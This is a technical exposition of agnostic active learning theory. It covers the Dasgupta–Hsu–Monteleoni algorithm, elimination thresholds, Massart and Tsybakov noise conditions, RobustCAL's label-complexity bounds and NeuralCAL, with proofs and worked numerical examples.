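Label counts don't include the computation A² needs. Steps 2 and 3 compute bounds for every classifier in V, and step 1 checks whether any two survivors disagree on each new example. This is easy for thresholds, since the lowest and highest survivors determine R. For linear separators in many dimensions, V is too complicated to list, and noise makes it harder to describe, because a classifier stays in V only if it makes few enough mistakes in every round. Balcan and colleagues call A² a proof of possibility and leave open whether it, or any other agnostic active learner, could run efficiently for some classes.

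## The Dasgupta–Hsu–Monteleoni algorithm: inferring labels instead of listing classifiers

A² needs the version space mainly to decide whether to request an example's label. A 2007 algorithm by Dasgupta and colleagues makes this decision without listing the surviving classifiers. For each new example, it trains two classifiers, one for each possible label, and requests the label only if the two do about equally well on the data so far. Like CAL, it processes a stream of unlabelled examples one by one, and like A², it works under any kind of noise. Dasgupta later called it DHM after its inventors' initials, while Hsu calls it Agnostic CAL.

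### An implicit version space

The idea is simplest without noise. CAL's version space consists of the classifiers that fit every label recorded so far, so the recorded labels describe it completely. To find out whether the surviving classifiers disagree about a new example x, CAL can search H for a classifier that fits all the recorded labels and labels x as +, and for another that fits them and labels x as −. If both exist, CAL requests the label. If only one exists, all surviving classifiers give x the same label. For linear separators, each search is a linear program, an optimization problem that standard software solves quickly.

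This test fails when labels are noisy, because H may contain no classifier that fits every label. DHM therefore stores examples whose labels it inferred in one set and examples whose labels it requested in another. The inferred labels are more dependable for finding h*, because with high probability h* agrees with all of them, while it may disagree with some of the requested labels. The version space now consists of all classifiers in H that fit every inferred label, and DHM never has to list them.

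When a new example x arrives and n examples are already stored, DHM does the following:

1. Train a classifier h₊ that labels x as +, fits every inferred label, and makes as few mistakes as possible on the requested set.
2. Train h₋ in the same way, except that it must label x as −.
3. Compute êrr(h₊) and êrr(h₋), the fractions of all n stored examples on which each classifier contradicts the stored label.
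4. If one of these errors exceeds the other by more than a threshold Δ, add x to the inferred set with the label that the better classifier gives it. Do the same if only one of the two classifiers exists.
5. Otherwise request the label and add x to the requested set.

At the end of the stream, DHM trains one more classifier and returns it. This classifier must fit every inferred label and make as few mistakes as possible on the requested set.

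Suppose DHM has stored 1,000 e-mails. The best classifier that labels a new e-mail as spam makes 180 mistakes on them, and the best one that labels it as not spam makes 40, so their error rates differ by 0.14. If Δ is below 0.14, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and DHM records "not spam" without requesting the label.

### Why invented labels do no harm

The threshold Δ comes from a uniform convergence bound, which applies to independent random samples from D. The stored examples don't appear to be such a sample, since DHM selected the examples in the requested set because their labels were in doubt and supplied its own labels for the inferred set.

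The selection is harmless because DHM keeps every example in the stream, putting each into one of the two sets. Together the sets contain n independent draws of x, which would form an ordinary random sample from D if they all had their true labels. This rules out the failure in the earlier example, where the learner discarded h* because it saw only examples from region A.

The made-up labels are harmless for a different reason. DHM needs only the difference between two classifiers' errors under the true labels. It can compute this difference without the true labels of the inferred set, though it cannot compute either error. Suppose 600 of 1,000 stored examples have inferred labels, and 30 of those labels are false. Two classifiers fit all 600 inferred labels and make 20 and 50 mistakes on the other 400 examples. Under the stored labels, their errors are 0.02 and 0.05. Under the true labels,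 each makes the same 30 extra mistakes, so the errors are 0.05 and 0.08. The difference is 0.03 in both cases. As Dasgupta explains, false inferred labels shift the error of every surviving classifier by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged.

A² relies on a similar cancellation outside the region of disagreement, but it has to draw a new sample whenever that region changes. DHM compares classifiers on a sample from all of D and can keep every label it has requested.

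The same design avoids the failure in Dasgupta's example of four groups on a line, where a common heuristic never requests labels from one of the two small groups in the middle. If the first examples all come from the two outer groups, every threshold between those groups fits them equally well. For a new example from either small group, h₊ and h₋ then have the same error, so DHM requests the label.

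### A threshold that depends on the errors

The 2γ rule gives a valid threshold, Δ = 2γ, but using it would lead to too many label requests, so Dasgupta and colleagues chose a different one.

The bound with a fixed γ allows for the worst case, a classifier that errs half the time. The empirical error of a classifier that rarely errs varies much less from sample to sample. Hsu explains this through the variance of the empirical error on n examples, err(h)(1 − err(h))/n. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.005 for a classifier with a true error of one half and about 0.001 for one with an error of 1%. A classifier that is always right has an empirical error of zero on every sample.

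A normalized bound takes this into account. The version that DHM uses goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Let

α = √( (4/n) · ln(8·S(H, 2n)/δ) ),

where S(H, 2n) is the shattering coefficient for 2n points. On a random sample of n labelled examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies

err(h) − êrr(h) ≤ α² + α√êrr(h)

and

êrr(h) − err(h) ≤ α√êrr(h).

For a classifier with no mistakes on the sample, the allowance is only α², which shrinks like 1/n up to a logarithmic factor. For a classifier that often makes mistakes, the square-root term dominates and shrinks like 1/√n.

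DHM needs a bound of this kind for the difference between two errors. Only two kinds of examples contribute to the difference between h and h′: those that only h gets wrong and those that only h′ gets wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues apply the normalized bound to both kinds. Since a pair of classifiers can label the sample in at most S(H, 2n)² ways, the shattering coefficient enters squared. The bound must also hold after every example in the stream, so the n-th application gets a failure probability of δ/(n² + n), the same division that A² uses. This gives

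β = √( (4/n) · ln(8(n² + n)·S(H, 2n)²/δ) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, for every n and every two classifiers h and h′ that fit all the inferred labels,

êrr(h) − êrr(h′) ≤ err(h) − err(h′) + β² + β(√êrr(h) + √êrr(h′)).

Here êrr is again the error under the stored labels. The two classifiers can differ only on requested examples, whose labels are real, so the mistakes that only h makes are all among its stored mistakes. The threshold is the allowance in this bound, computed for the two classifiers that DHM has just trained:

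Δ = β² + β(√êrr(h₊) + √êrr(h₋)).

For thresholds on a line, S(H, 2n) is 2n + 1. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 43 and β is about 0.13. If h₊ and h₋ both fit the stored labels perfectly, Δ is about 0.017. If both err on 10% of the stored examples, Δ is about 0.10. With the same failure probability, the bound with a fixed γ gives a threshold of about 0.12 in both cases.

### How low errors save labels

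The normalized bound hardly helps at an error of 10% and this sample size, but it makes a large difference at low error rates, and that difference grows with n.

Take thresholds on uniformly distributed data without noise, with h* at 0.5, and a new example at distance s from 0.5. The classifier that labels it correctly makes no mistakes. The other one has to move its threshold past the new example, so it is wrong about everything in between, roughly a fraction s of the stored examples. DHM therefore requests the label only if

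s ≤ β² + β√s,

which holds when s is at most about 2.6β². After 10,000 examples this distance is 0.045, and DHM requests labels for about 9% of new examples. After a million examples it requests about 0.13%. The fixed allowance 2γ would lead it to request about 23% at the first point and 2.8% at the second. Over the whole million, that adds up to about 8,000 labels with the normalized bound and 51,000 with the fixed one, if we ignore random fluctuations. The first number grows like the square of log n and the second roughly like √n.

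When labels are noisy, the inferred labels help keep Δ small. Both h₊ and h₋ fit the inferred set, so they make mistakes only on the requested set, and êrr divides these mistakes by all n examples. If h* contradicts 10% of the requested labels and DHM has requested labels for a fifth of the stream, the stored error of h* is 2%. Two classifiers with that error give a Δ of about 0.055 after 10,000 examples, compared with 0.10 if DHM had requested every label. A smaller Δ leads to fewer requests, which lowers the stored errors further.

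### Why the target classifier fits every inferred label

Eliminating h* in DHM would mean inferring a label that h* contradicts. Dasgupta and colleagues prove by induction that this never happens as long as the bound on differences holds. In the base case, the inferred set is empty, so h* fits it.

Suppose h* fits all the labels inferred so far, and DHM infers that the next example x is −. DHM may do this because no classifier in H both fits those labels and labels x as +. In that case, since h* fits those labels, it must also label x as −.

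The other possible reason is that êrr(h₊) exceeds êrr(h₋) by more than Δ. Suppose h* nevertheless labels x as +. Write a, b and c for the square roots of êrr(h*), êrr(h₊) and êrr(h₋). Then:

- a ≥ b, because h* meets the conditions that h₊ had to meet, and h₊ makes the fewest mistakes of all such classifiers.
- b² − c² > β² + β(b + c), because the difference exceeded Δ.
- b > β, because the previous line implies b² > β².
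- a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) ≥ β(a − b), because a + b is larger than β.

Adding the second and fourth lines gives

a² − c² > β² + β(a + c).

The left side is êrr(h*) − êrr(h₋), and the right side bounds how far this difference can exceed err(h*) − err(h₋). So err(h*) would be greater than err(h₋), which is impossible because h* has the lowest true error in H. Therefore h* labels x as −. The argument for an inferred + is the same with the signs exchanged.

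The last two steps of the list would be unnecessary if the allowance were fixed. They are needed because DHM computes Δ from the error of h₊, but the bound for h* uses the error of h* itself, which may be larger than that of h₊ and so allow a larger difference. The proof shows that the error of h* grows faster than its allowance.

### How many labels it needs

The classifier that DHM returns makes no more mistakes on the stored labels than h* does, because h* also fits every inferred label. From this and the bound on differences, Dasgupta and colleagues derive that after m examples its excess error is at most

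3β² + 2β√ν,

with β taken at n = m. For an excess error of ε, the stream needs on the order of (d/ε)(1 + ν/ε) examples, up to logarithmic factors. This is also the number of labels a passive learner needs. Since DHM requests at most one label per example, it never needs many more labels than a passive learner, even if it fails to infer any.

How many it saves depends on the disagreement coefficient θ, which limits how much of the distribution the classifiers near h* can disagree about. Suppose DHM requests the label of x, and let h be whichever of h₊ and h₋ disagrees with h* there. The request means that the stored error of h was not much higher than that of its competitor. Dasgupta and colleagues show that the true error of h is then at most 3ν + 15.5β². Wherever h and h* differ, one of them is wrong, so the distance between them is at most

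err(h) + ν ≤ 4ν + 15.5β².

The example x therefore lies in the region of disagreement of the classifiers within this distance of h*. By the definition of θ, this region has probability at most θ(4ν + 15.5β²), which limits how often DHM requests a label. Summed over a stream of m examples, the expected number of requests is at most on the order of

θ·(νm + d·log²m + log(1/δ)·log m).

Substituting the value of m that gives an excess error of ε leads to about

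θ·d·(log²(1/ε) + ν²/ε²)

labels, leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. When ε is much smaller than ν, a passive learner needs about dν/ε², so DHM reduces the count by a factor of about θν. For thresholds, where θ is 2, and ν = 0.01, that would be 50 times fewer labels if the constants were equal. The term dν²/ε² is unavoidable. Dasgupta gives a lower bound like Kääriäinen's, but with the factor d, that applies to every class of VC dimension d for some distribution.

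The general bound for A² contains θ², and Hsu notes that a better analysis alone could not remove the square, because Hanneke proved that A² can need on the order of θ² labels. Hanneke had asked whether every agnostic active learner has this problem, and DHM is one that does not. The square comes from the fixed allowance in A². With a normalized bound, detecting an error difference of order 1/θ takes only on the order of θ labels when the errors are low. For linear separators on uniform data, the dependence on the dimension therefore falls from d² to d^(3/2), a factor of ten in 100 dimensions. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that normalized bounds might improve A² in the same way.

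The constants are large, however. Hsu's version of the label bound contains a constant that the proof shows only to be at most 25. If we use 25, the bound for thresholds without noise exceeds the length of the stream until the stream reaches about 150,000 examples. Hsu calls the value of 25 almost certainly loose, and the direct calculation above supports this, since it gives about 2,800 requests in the first 10,000 examples.

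### Early experiments

Dasgupta and colleagues tested DHM on small artificial problems. Each stream had 10,000 examples, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and they repeated every experiment 20 times.

In the first experiment, H was the class of thresholds, with h* at 0.5. The researchers added noise in two ways. In one, they flipped each label with the same probability ν, for ν = 0, 0.1 and 0.2. In the other, they concentrated the noise near the boundary by labeling x as + with probability 0.5 + (x − 0.5)/(4ν), cut off at 0 and 1. With ν = 0.1, labels next to the boundary are nearly random, and labels more than 0.2 away from it are always right.

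With evenly spread noise, the number of label requests grew roughly logarithmically with the number of examples, m. This is slower than the label bound, whose θνm term grows linearly in m. The bound holds for even the worst kind of noise, and random flips are much easier to handle, as they are for A². With noise near the boundary, the number of requests grew as a power of m, but slower than linearly. Thresholds close to h* are then almost as good as h*, so DHM needs many labels to separate them.

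The second experiment used intervals of length 0.1 and 0.2, with random label flips at ν = 0 and ν = 0.1. At first DHM requested every label, because a new example far from the interval could be the only + in a tiny interval of its own, and DHM can rule this out only after it has seen enough examples from the real interval. This phase lasted about twice as long for the shorter interval, since its duration was roughly proportional to one over the interval's length. Afterward, DHM requested far fewer labels.

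Dasgupta and colleagues also recorded where the requests fell in two runs. In the run with the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and 10% noise, DHM requested 2,141 of 10,000 labels. The first 400 requests were spread over the whole line, and later ones gathered around the two ends of the interval. In the other run, which used rectangles in the plane, 1% noise and a stream of 1,000 examples, DHM requested 509 labels, and its requests also moved towards the boundary of the target rectangle.

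The experiments are only a first demonstration, in one or two dimensions and with classes for which training is easy. The plots show the number of requests but not the error of the resulting classifiers, so the conclusion that DHM matched a passive learner's error comes from the theory. Dasgupta and colleagues also do not give the constants they used in Δ, which must have been smaller than the ones in the formula. In the interval run, a classifier that labels everything − errs on 26% of the examples and h* errs on 10%. With the formula's constants and δ = 0.05, Δ falls below this difference of 0.16 only after about 9,300 examples, so DHM would have requested nearly every label in the stream.

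The proof covers only the prescribed threshold Δ. Hsu warns that the constants in this threshold may cancel the benefit of active learning in practice, while a smaller threshold risks eliminating h*.

### A² rebuilt from training runs

The method of two forced classifiers also works for A². Dasgupta and colleagues describe a version that never lists the version space and uses the same training subroutine as DHM. It starts with a fixed pool of unlabelled examples, on the order of d/ε² of them, which stands in for the distribution D. All pool examples are uncertain at first. Each phase then works as follows:

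1. Request labels for a random sample of the uncertain examples.
2. For each uncertain example, train h₊ and h₋ as in DHM and compare their errors on this sample.
3. If the errors differ by more than the threshold, infer the example's label and remove it from the uncertain examples.
4. If more than half of the uncertain examples remain, repeat the phase with a sample twice as large. Otherwise begin the next phase with the remaining ones.

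The uncertain examples take the place of the region of disagreement, and the algorithm can find the region's probability by counting them. As in the original A², h* is the best remaining classifier inside the region. The algorithm could infer a label that h* contradicts only if one of the trained classifiers were better than h* there, so h* survives. The upper limit on the number of labels carries over from A², as do the results for thresholds and for linear separators on uniform data.

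This version needs a great deal of training. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the pool has on the order of 100,000 examples, and after the first sample alone, each requires two training runs. Hsu saves almost half of these runs by training one unrestricted classifier per sample and then, for each uncertain example, a second classifier that must disagree with the first on that example. Hsu also points out that DHM decides about each example when it arrives and never returns to it, while the rebuilt A² can take the whole pool into account but has no obvious way to incorporate unlabelled examples that arrive later.

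### What the training subroutine has to do

Instead of listing classifiers, both algorithms use a subroutine to find one that fits every inferred label and makes as few mistakes as possible on the requested labels. The number of mistakes is called the 0–1 loss, because each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0. Minimizing it is easy for intervals on a line or rectangles in the plane. For linear separators in many dimensions, the problem is computationally hard in the worst case, and no efficient method is known when the labels are noisy.

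A passive learner that wants the best classifier in H faces the same difficult minimization, and agnostic active learning is at least as hard. Dasgupta and colleagues add that DHM trains only on examples from the original distribution, rather than constructing artificial training problems that could be harder, so its training problems are pathological only if the data are.

In practice, programs replace the 0–1 loss with a penalty that is easier to minimize. Support vector machines, for example, use a convex penalty that grows with an example's distance on the wrong side of the boundary, and can treat the inferred labels as strict constraints. But DHM's guarantees then no longer apply, because the proof assumes that h₊ makes the fewest mistakes of all classifiers that label x as +. If an approximate method misses h* and returns a much worse h₊, the difference can exceed Δ even though h* labels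 x as +, and DHM infers the wrong label.

DHM cannot recover from such an error, because every classifier it trains afterwards has to fit the label that h* contradicts. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, list this brittleness among the main drawbacks of version spaces, explicit or implicit. Another drawback is that the stored data are hard to reuse, because the inferred labels follow the best classifier in H. A researcher who later switches to a richer class would train it partly on that classifier's mistakes.

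Oracular CAL, a modification in Hsu's thesis, removes most of the constraints. It trains one classifier on all stored examples and treats the inferred labels like any others, so the classifier may contradict them. It then trains a second classifier whose only constraint is that it must disagree with the first about x. The inferred labels still cannot count against h*, because when they differ from the true labels they replace, h* makes fewer mistakes and any classifier that disagrees with h* on those examples makes more.

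But if two classifiers contradict different inferred labels, the difference between their errors is no longer the same under the stored labels as under the true ones, so DHM's threshold does not apply. Oracular CAL uses a more cautious threshold, set as if the first classifier disagreed with h* on every requested example, and its bound on the number of labels requested is somewhat higher. It still stores inferred labels, which Beygelzimer and colleagues avoid by giving each requested label a weight that corrects for the probability of requesting it.

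## Tighter elimination thresholds when label noise is low

The thresholds in A² and DHM allow for random variation in each classifier's error rate. But a learner can tell whether h is worse than h* from the difference between their error rates alone, and that difference is small on any sample where the two classifiers rarely disagree. In 2006 Vladimir Koltchinskii published bounds for passive learning that use this fact, and Hanneke later adapted them to active learning. The analysis also assumes a limit on how often labels are nearly random. Under that assumption, the advantage of active learning grows as ε shrinks, whereas the earlier bounds guarantee at most a constant-factor advantage for any fixed ν above zero.

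### The variance of a difference

Suppose the classifiers are 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds on uniformly distributed data, with h* at 0.50. On 20,000 random examples, h* and the threshold h at 0.51 give different labels to about 200. The 2γ rule removes a classifier only if it makes over 650 more mistakes than the best performer, so the rule keeps h even if h is wrong on all 200.

For each example, let Z be 1 if only h errs, −1 if only h* errs, and 0 otherwise. The average of Z over the sample is êrr(h) − êrr(h*), and its expected value is err(h) − ν. Z is zero wherever the two classifiers agree, so its variance is at most ρ, the probability that they disagree. Bernstein's inequality, a refinement of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account, and the union bound then give, with probability at least 1 − δ for all N classifiers at once,

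|(êrr(h) − êrr(h*)) − (err(h) − ν)| ≤ √(2ρL/n) + 4L/(3n), where L = ln(2N/δ).

For ρ = 1 the first term is exactly 2γ, so the old rule in effect assumes that every pair of classifiers disagrees on every example. For ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the whole bound is about 0.004, or 79 mistakes on 20,000 examples. Suppose an annotator flips 10% of the labels at random. On the 200 examples where the threshold classifiers h and h* disagree, h makes about 180 mistakes and h* about 20. The gap of 160 exceeds 79, so h can now be removed.

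The learner does not know h*, so it cannot compute ρ. But as long as h* is in the version space V, ρ is at most the diameter of V, the largest probability with which two classifiers in V disagree. The learner can estimate the diameter from unlabelled examples. As V shrinks around h*, its diameter falls and the threshold tightens.

### Noise conditions

A small diameter requires that classifiers with low excess error also lie close to h*. This condition fails in Kääriäinen's lower bound, where two classifiers with almost equal errors disagree on a sizable region. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, concludes from this result that a label bound that describes the noise only by ν must grow like 1/ε² whenever ν is above zero. A better bound has to describe the noise in more detail.

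Let p(x) be the probability that example x has the label +. The Bayes classifier predicts + where p(x) is at least 1/2 and − elsewhere, and no classifier of any kind has a lower error. For now, suppose that it belongs to H, so that it is h*. Two common conditions limit how often p(x) is close to 1/2:

- Massart noise: for some constant c > 0, p(x) differs from 1/2 by at least c on every example, apart from a set of probability zero.
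- Tsybakov noise: for some constants C and b > 0 and every t > 0, p(x) is within t of 1/2 on a set of examples of probability at most C·t^b.

Both lead to a third condition, the Bernstein condition, which the proofs use directly. It requires constants a and α, with α between 0 and 1, such that every h in H satisfies

P(h ≠ h*) ≤ a·(err(h) − ν)^α.

On an example where h disagrees with h*, its probability of error is higher than that of h* by |2p(x) − 1|. Under Massart noise this gap is at least 2c, so the excess error of h is at least 2c times its distance from h*. The Bernstein condition then holds with α = 1 and a = 1/(2c). If 10% of labels are flipped at random, c is 0.4 and a is 1.25.

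Under Tsybakov noise, let ρ again be the distance between h and h*, and choose t so that C·t^b = ρ/2. At least half of the disagreement then falls on examples where p(x) is more than t away from 1/2. The excess error is therefore at least 2t·ρ/2 = tρ. Substituting t = (ρ/(2C))^(1/b) and solving for ρ gives the Bernstein condition with α = b/(1 + b).

DHM's experiment with noise near the boundary used p(x) = 0.5 + (x − 0.5)/0.4 for ν = 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1. It is within t of 1/2 on an interval of length 0.8t, so b = 1 and α = 1/2. A threshold at distance r from h* has excess error 2.5r² for r up to 0.2. Thresholds with excess error at most 0.01 therefore lie within 0.063 of h*, compared with 0.0125 under 10% random flips.

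Hanneke notes that α can be high either because few examples lie near the decision boundary or because p(x) moves quickly away from 1/2 as x moves away from the boundary. When α = 0 and a = 1, the condition always holds, so it places no restriction on the distribution.

### RobustCAL

*Activized Learning* describes a simple algorithm that exploits these conditions. Researchers now know it as RobustCAL. It processes a stream of unlabelled examples in batches, each twice as large as the one before:

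1. If the classifiers in V disagree about an example, request its label. Otherwise record the label they all give it.
2. At the end of the batch, compute êrr(h) on the whole batch for every h in V, and let ĥ be the classifier with the lowest value.
3. Remove every h for which êrr(h) − êrr(ĥ) exceeds a threshold U.
4. Start the next batch with the smaller V and no stored labels.

It stops when it has used up its label budget, and returns any classifier in V.

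As in DHM, false inferred labels do not change the differences in error between classifiers in V. RobustCAL keeps every example, so each batch is a random sample from D. Because V depends only on earlier batches, the current batch is a fresh sample for comparing its classifiers.

For a finite class, U could be the Bernstein bound above with the diameter of V in place of ρ. RobustCAL instead uses a version of Koltchinskii's bound that also works for infinite classes. For the i-th batch, with n examples,

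U = 12·R̂ + 34·√(D̂·ℓ/n) + 752·ℓ/n, where ℓ = ln(32i²/δ).

D̂, an empirical version of the diameter, is the largest fraction of the batch on which two classifiers in V disagree. R̂ is a local Rademacher complexity, which measures how well differences between the classifiers in V can match random signs. To compute it, the learner randomly assigns each example +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each pair h and h′ in V, it adds up the signs of the examples that only h labels +, subtracts the signs of those that only h′ labels +, and divides by n. R̂ is the largest result over all pairs.

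R̂ replaces ln N or the VC dimension. It is "local" because it is computed only over V, so it falls as V shrinks, while the VC dimension of H stays the same. Neither R̂ nor D̂ depends on labels.

In passive learning, this approach is circular because the bound should cover only classifiers close to the best one, but the learner needs the bound to identify them. Koltchinskii resolves this by finding the smallest error level r at which the bound, computed only for classifiers with excess error up to about r, is a small fraction of r. RobustCAL doesn't need this search because it can use the V left over from the previous batch.

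The constants come from a proof and are far too large for small problems. With δ = 0.05, the last term of U alone exceeds 1 in every batch through the fourteenth, which has 8,192 examples. Error rates differ by at most 1, so RobustCAL cannot remove any classifier during the first 16,384 examples.

### Why the target classifier survives

Suppose that h* is in V at the start of a batch and that for every h in V the difference êrr(h) − êrr(h*) is within U of err(h) − ν. Applying this to ĥ gives

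êrr(h*) − êrr(ĥ) ≤ ν − err(ĥ) + U ≤ U,

where the last step holds because no classifier in H has a lower true error than h*. RobustCAL therefore keeps h*, and by induction h* survives every batch in which the bound holds. The i² in ℓ divides the failure probability among the batches, as in A².

Every surviving classifier has excess error at most 2U, by the same reasoning as for the 2γ rule. When U = 2γ, this is the earlier limit of 4γ.

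This proof does not depend on a noise condition. If the labels are noisier than assumed, V shrinks more slowly and the learner needs more labels, but the guarantee that h* stays in V is unchanged.

### One round of shrinkage

This example uses the same 1,000 thresholds, with labels that are nearly random next to the boundary (ν = 0.1 and α = 1/2), and U is the Bernstein bound with the diameter of V. If earlier batches have removed every threshold with excess error above 0.04, the remaining ones lie within 0.126 of h*, so the region of disagreement has probability 0.253, which is also the diameter of V. Ensuring that every surviving threshold has error within 0.01 of ν requires 2U ≤ 0.01. This takes about 220,000 examples if we ignore the division of δ among batches. Only the roughly 56,000 examples in the region of disagreement need labels.

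A passive learner with the fixed 2γ threshold needs about 850,000 labels to reach the same excess error. The tighter threshold reduces this to 220,000, and the smaller region reduces it further to 56,000.

After this round, the surviving classifiers lie within 0.063 of h*, half as far as before. To cut the excess error by another factor of four, to 0.0025, the learner needs about eight times as many examples. It needs only about four times as many labels, because the region has also halved.

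The general case works the same way. If all survivors have excess error at most e, the Bernstein condition puts them within a·e^α of h*. By the definition of the disagreement coefficient θ, their region of disagreement then has probability at most θ·a·e^α. The diameter is at most 2a·e^α, so reducing the excess error to e/2 takes on the order of a·L/e^(2−α) examples. Multiplying by the probability of the region gives on the order of

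θ·a²·L / e^(2−2α)

labels. For α below 1, each halving costs more than the last, and the final one dominates the total. For α = 1 every halving costs the same, so the total grows only with the number of halvings, log₂(1/ε).

*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) states the full bound for a class of VC dimension d. Up to a constant factor, RobustCAL needs at most

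a²·θ·(1/ε)^(2−2α)·(d·log(eθ) + log(log(1/ε)/δ))·log(1/ε)

labels, where e is now Euler's number and the cutoff in θ is a·ε^α.

### How much faster active learning becomes

Solving these bounds for the excess error gives its rate of decrease with the number of labels n. A passive learner that picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes reaches

((d·log n + log(1/δ))/n)^(1/(2−α)),

up to a constant, while active learning has the exponent 1/(2 − 2α). Leaving out logarithmic factors and assuming that θ is bounded, the rates compare as follows.

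| α | Passive learning | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1/2 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1) |
| 3/4 | n^(−4/5) | n^(−2) |
| 1 | n^(−1) | exponential in n |

At α = 1/2, reducing excess error tenfold takes about 32 times as many labels in passive learning and 10 times as many in active learning.

The same reasoning explains why label requests grew more slowly than the stream in DHM's experiment with noise near the boundary. For α = 1/2, the excess error after m examples is of order m^(−2/3) and the distance to h* is of order m^(−1/3). With a localized threshold, summing the request probabilities over the stream gives about m^(2/3) requests.

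These exponents do not require a localized bound. Hanneke proved that A² with its ordinary VC bound reaches, up to a constant,

(θ²·(d·log n + log(1/δ))·log n / n)^(1/(2−2α))

for α below 1. A² gets part of the benefit by sampling only inside the region of disagreement. If that region has probability Δ, then n examples from D include about Δn from the region. The 2γ rule applied to those, and rescaled to the whole distribution, allows a difference of

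Δ·2·√(L/(2Δn)) = √(2ΔL/n).

This is the main term of the Bernstein bound with Δ in place of ρ. For thresholds, the region is no larger than the diameter, so localization does not improve on A². In other classes, the region can be up to about θ times as large as the distances between the survivors, and a bound based on those distances then reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of θ.

Hanneke obtained this saving for DHM by replacing its threshold with three times Koltchinskii's bound. For α below 1 the modified algorithm achieves

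(θ·(d·log n + log(1/δ))/n)^(1/(2−2α)),

with θ in place of θ² and one logarithm fewer. For α = 1 the proof has a drawback: the excess error falls exponentially in √n, whereas the bound for A² is exponential in n up to logarithmic factors. Hanneke did not know whether DHM's original threshold would also achieve the better dependence on θ.

The exponent cannot improve if the noise is described only by a and α. Rui Castro and Robert Nowak proved a matching lower bound for threshold classifiers, and Hanneke extended it to every nontrivial class. The bounds above match this lower bound up to logarithmic factors when θ is bounded.

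When θ is not bounded, the advantage over passive learning can disappear, because θ can be as large as ε^(−α) at the cutoff ε^α, which exactly cancels the gain. This happens partly because the algorithms request every label in the region of disagreement. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) proves that, except at extreme parameter values, the best possible active learner needs fewer labels than the best passive learner under Tsybakov noise for any class of finite VC dimension.

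For some practical classes, θ grows slowly enough. *A Compression Technique* considers linear separators of data with k features, drawn from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussian distributions in which the features are uncorrelated within each component. In this setting, θ is at most of order log(1/r)^(k−1) at cutoff r. Under Massart noise, RobustCAL then needs on the order of log(1/ε)^(k+1)·log(1/δ) labels, while a passive learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε in the worst case. The constant depends on k, and the power of the logarithm grows with k, so the result matters mainly when there are few features and ε is very small.

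### What the learner has to know

Castro and Nowak developed the first algorithms with these faster rates for threshold classifiers, and Maria-Florina Balcan, Andrei Broder and Tong Zhang did so for linear separators. These algorithms take the noise parameters as inputs, which is risky because a learner that sets its elimination thresholds using too high an α may eliminate h*.

RobustCAL takes only H, δ and a label budget as inputs, so it can run without a, α, ν or θ. It computes R̂ and D̂ from the examples and the current V, and both shrink quickly if the noise is low. Every surviving classifier has excess error at most 2U, and U can be computed, so the algorithm can also report a bound on excess error as it runs. The number of labels needed to reach a given ε can't be computed beforehand, because it depends on a, α and θ.

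The guarantee above holds with probability 1 − δ for a fixed δ. To bound the average excess error instead, Hanneke sets δ to a value that depends on α and the budget. A procedure for choosing δ automatically would remove this dependence.

### When the Bayes classifier lies outside the class

We derived the Bernstein condition from Massart or Tsybakov noise by assuming that h* is the Bayes classifier. If H does not contain the Bayes classifier, the Bernstein condition can fail even when the labels have no noise.

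Suppose the data are uniform on the line from 0 to 1, and the true label is + between 0.2 and 0.4 and above 0.6, and − elsewhere. The thresholds at 0.2 and 0.6 each misclassify 20% of the examples, and no threshold does better, so both have zero excess error. But they disagree on 40% of the examples, so the condition fails for every a and every α > 0. RobustCAL keeps both thresholds and continues to request labels for at least 40% of the stream.

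If the first + interval ends at 0.3 instead, the Bayes classifier still lies outside H, but the threshold at 0.6 is now clearly the best, with an error of 0.1 compared with 0.3 for the threshold at 0.2. The Bernstein condition then holds with α = 1 and a = 2, and the fast rates return. The condition therefore depends on how well H fits the data as much as on the noise in the labels.

Even when the condition holds, a learner confined to H cannot achieve error below ν. A richer class lowers ν but raises the VC dimension. Hanneke handles this trade-off with a nested sequence of classes H₁, H₂ and so on, such as decision trees of increasing depth. The algorithm runs the modified DHM on each class, starting with the largest, and gives the i-th class n/(2i²) of the n labels. The classifier it trains for each class must also fit the labels inferred in the runs for all larger classes. The algorithm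 discards any classifier whose error is significantly above that of the classifiers from larger classes, then returns the remaining classifier from the smallest class.

Let ν_i be the lowest error in the i-th class and ν_∞ the limit of these errors. The error of the returned classifier exceeds ν_∞ by at most 3(ν_i − ν_∞) plus the excess error bound of the modified DHM for the i-th class. This holds for the best i among the classes that satisfy the noise condition, and the algorithm does not need this i as input.

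### NeuralCAL: choosing a network class for a target error

NeuralCAL applies RobustCAL's approach to neural networks, using a single network class whose size depends on ε. *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (2022) introduced it, and in the thesis *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu (2023) includes it among the first deep active learning algorithms with nearly optimal label complexity. NeuralCAL assumes Tsybakov noise and label probabilities p(x) that vary smoothly with x. The Bayes classifier need not belong to the network class.

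The analysis uses known results on how well networks approximate smooth functions and on their VC dimension. Suppose there are k features and p(x) has s bounded derivatives. A network with on the order of τ^(−k/s) weights, up to logarithmic factors, can approximate p(x) to within τ everywhere. If it predicts + whenever its output is at least 1/2, it can disagree with the Bayes classifier only where p(x) is within τ of 1/2. Under Tsybakov noise, such examples have probability at most C·τ^b, and disagreeing on one adds at most 2τ to the expected error on that example. The best network's error therefore exceeds the Bayes error by at most 2C·τ^(1+b), which is of order ε for τ = ε^(1/(1+b)).

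This also repairs the Bernstein condition. Let g be the Bayes classifier and h* the best network. If err(h*) is within ε of err(g), a network h with excess error e satisfies

P(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ g) + P(h* ≠ g) ≤ a·(e + ε)^α + a·ε^α.

When e ≥ ε, this is at most 4a·e^α. So until the survivors reach the target accuracy, they get closer to h* as their excess error falls, just as they would if the class contained g.

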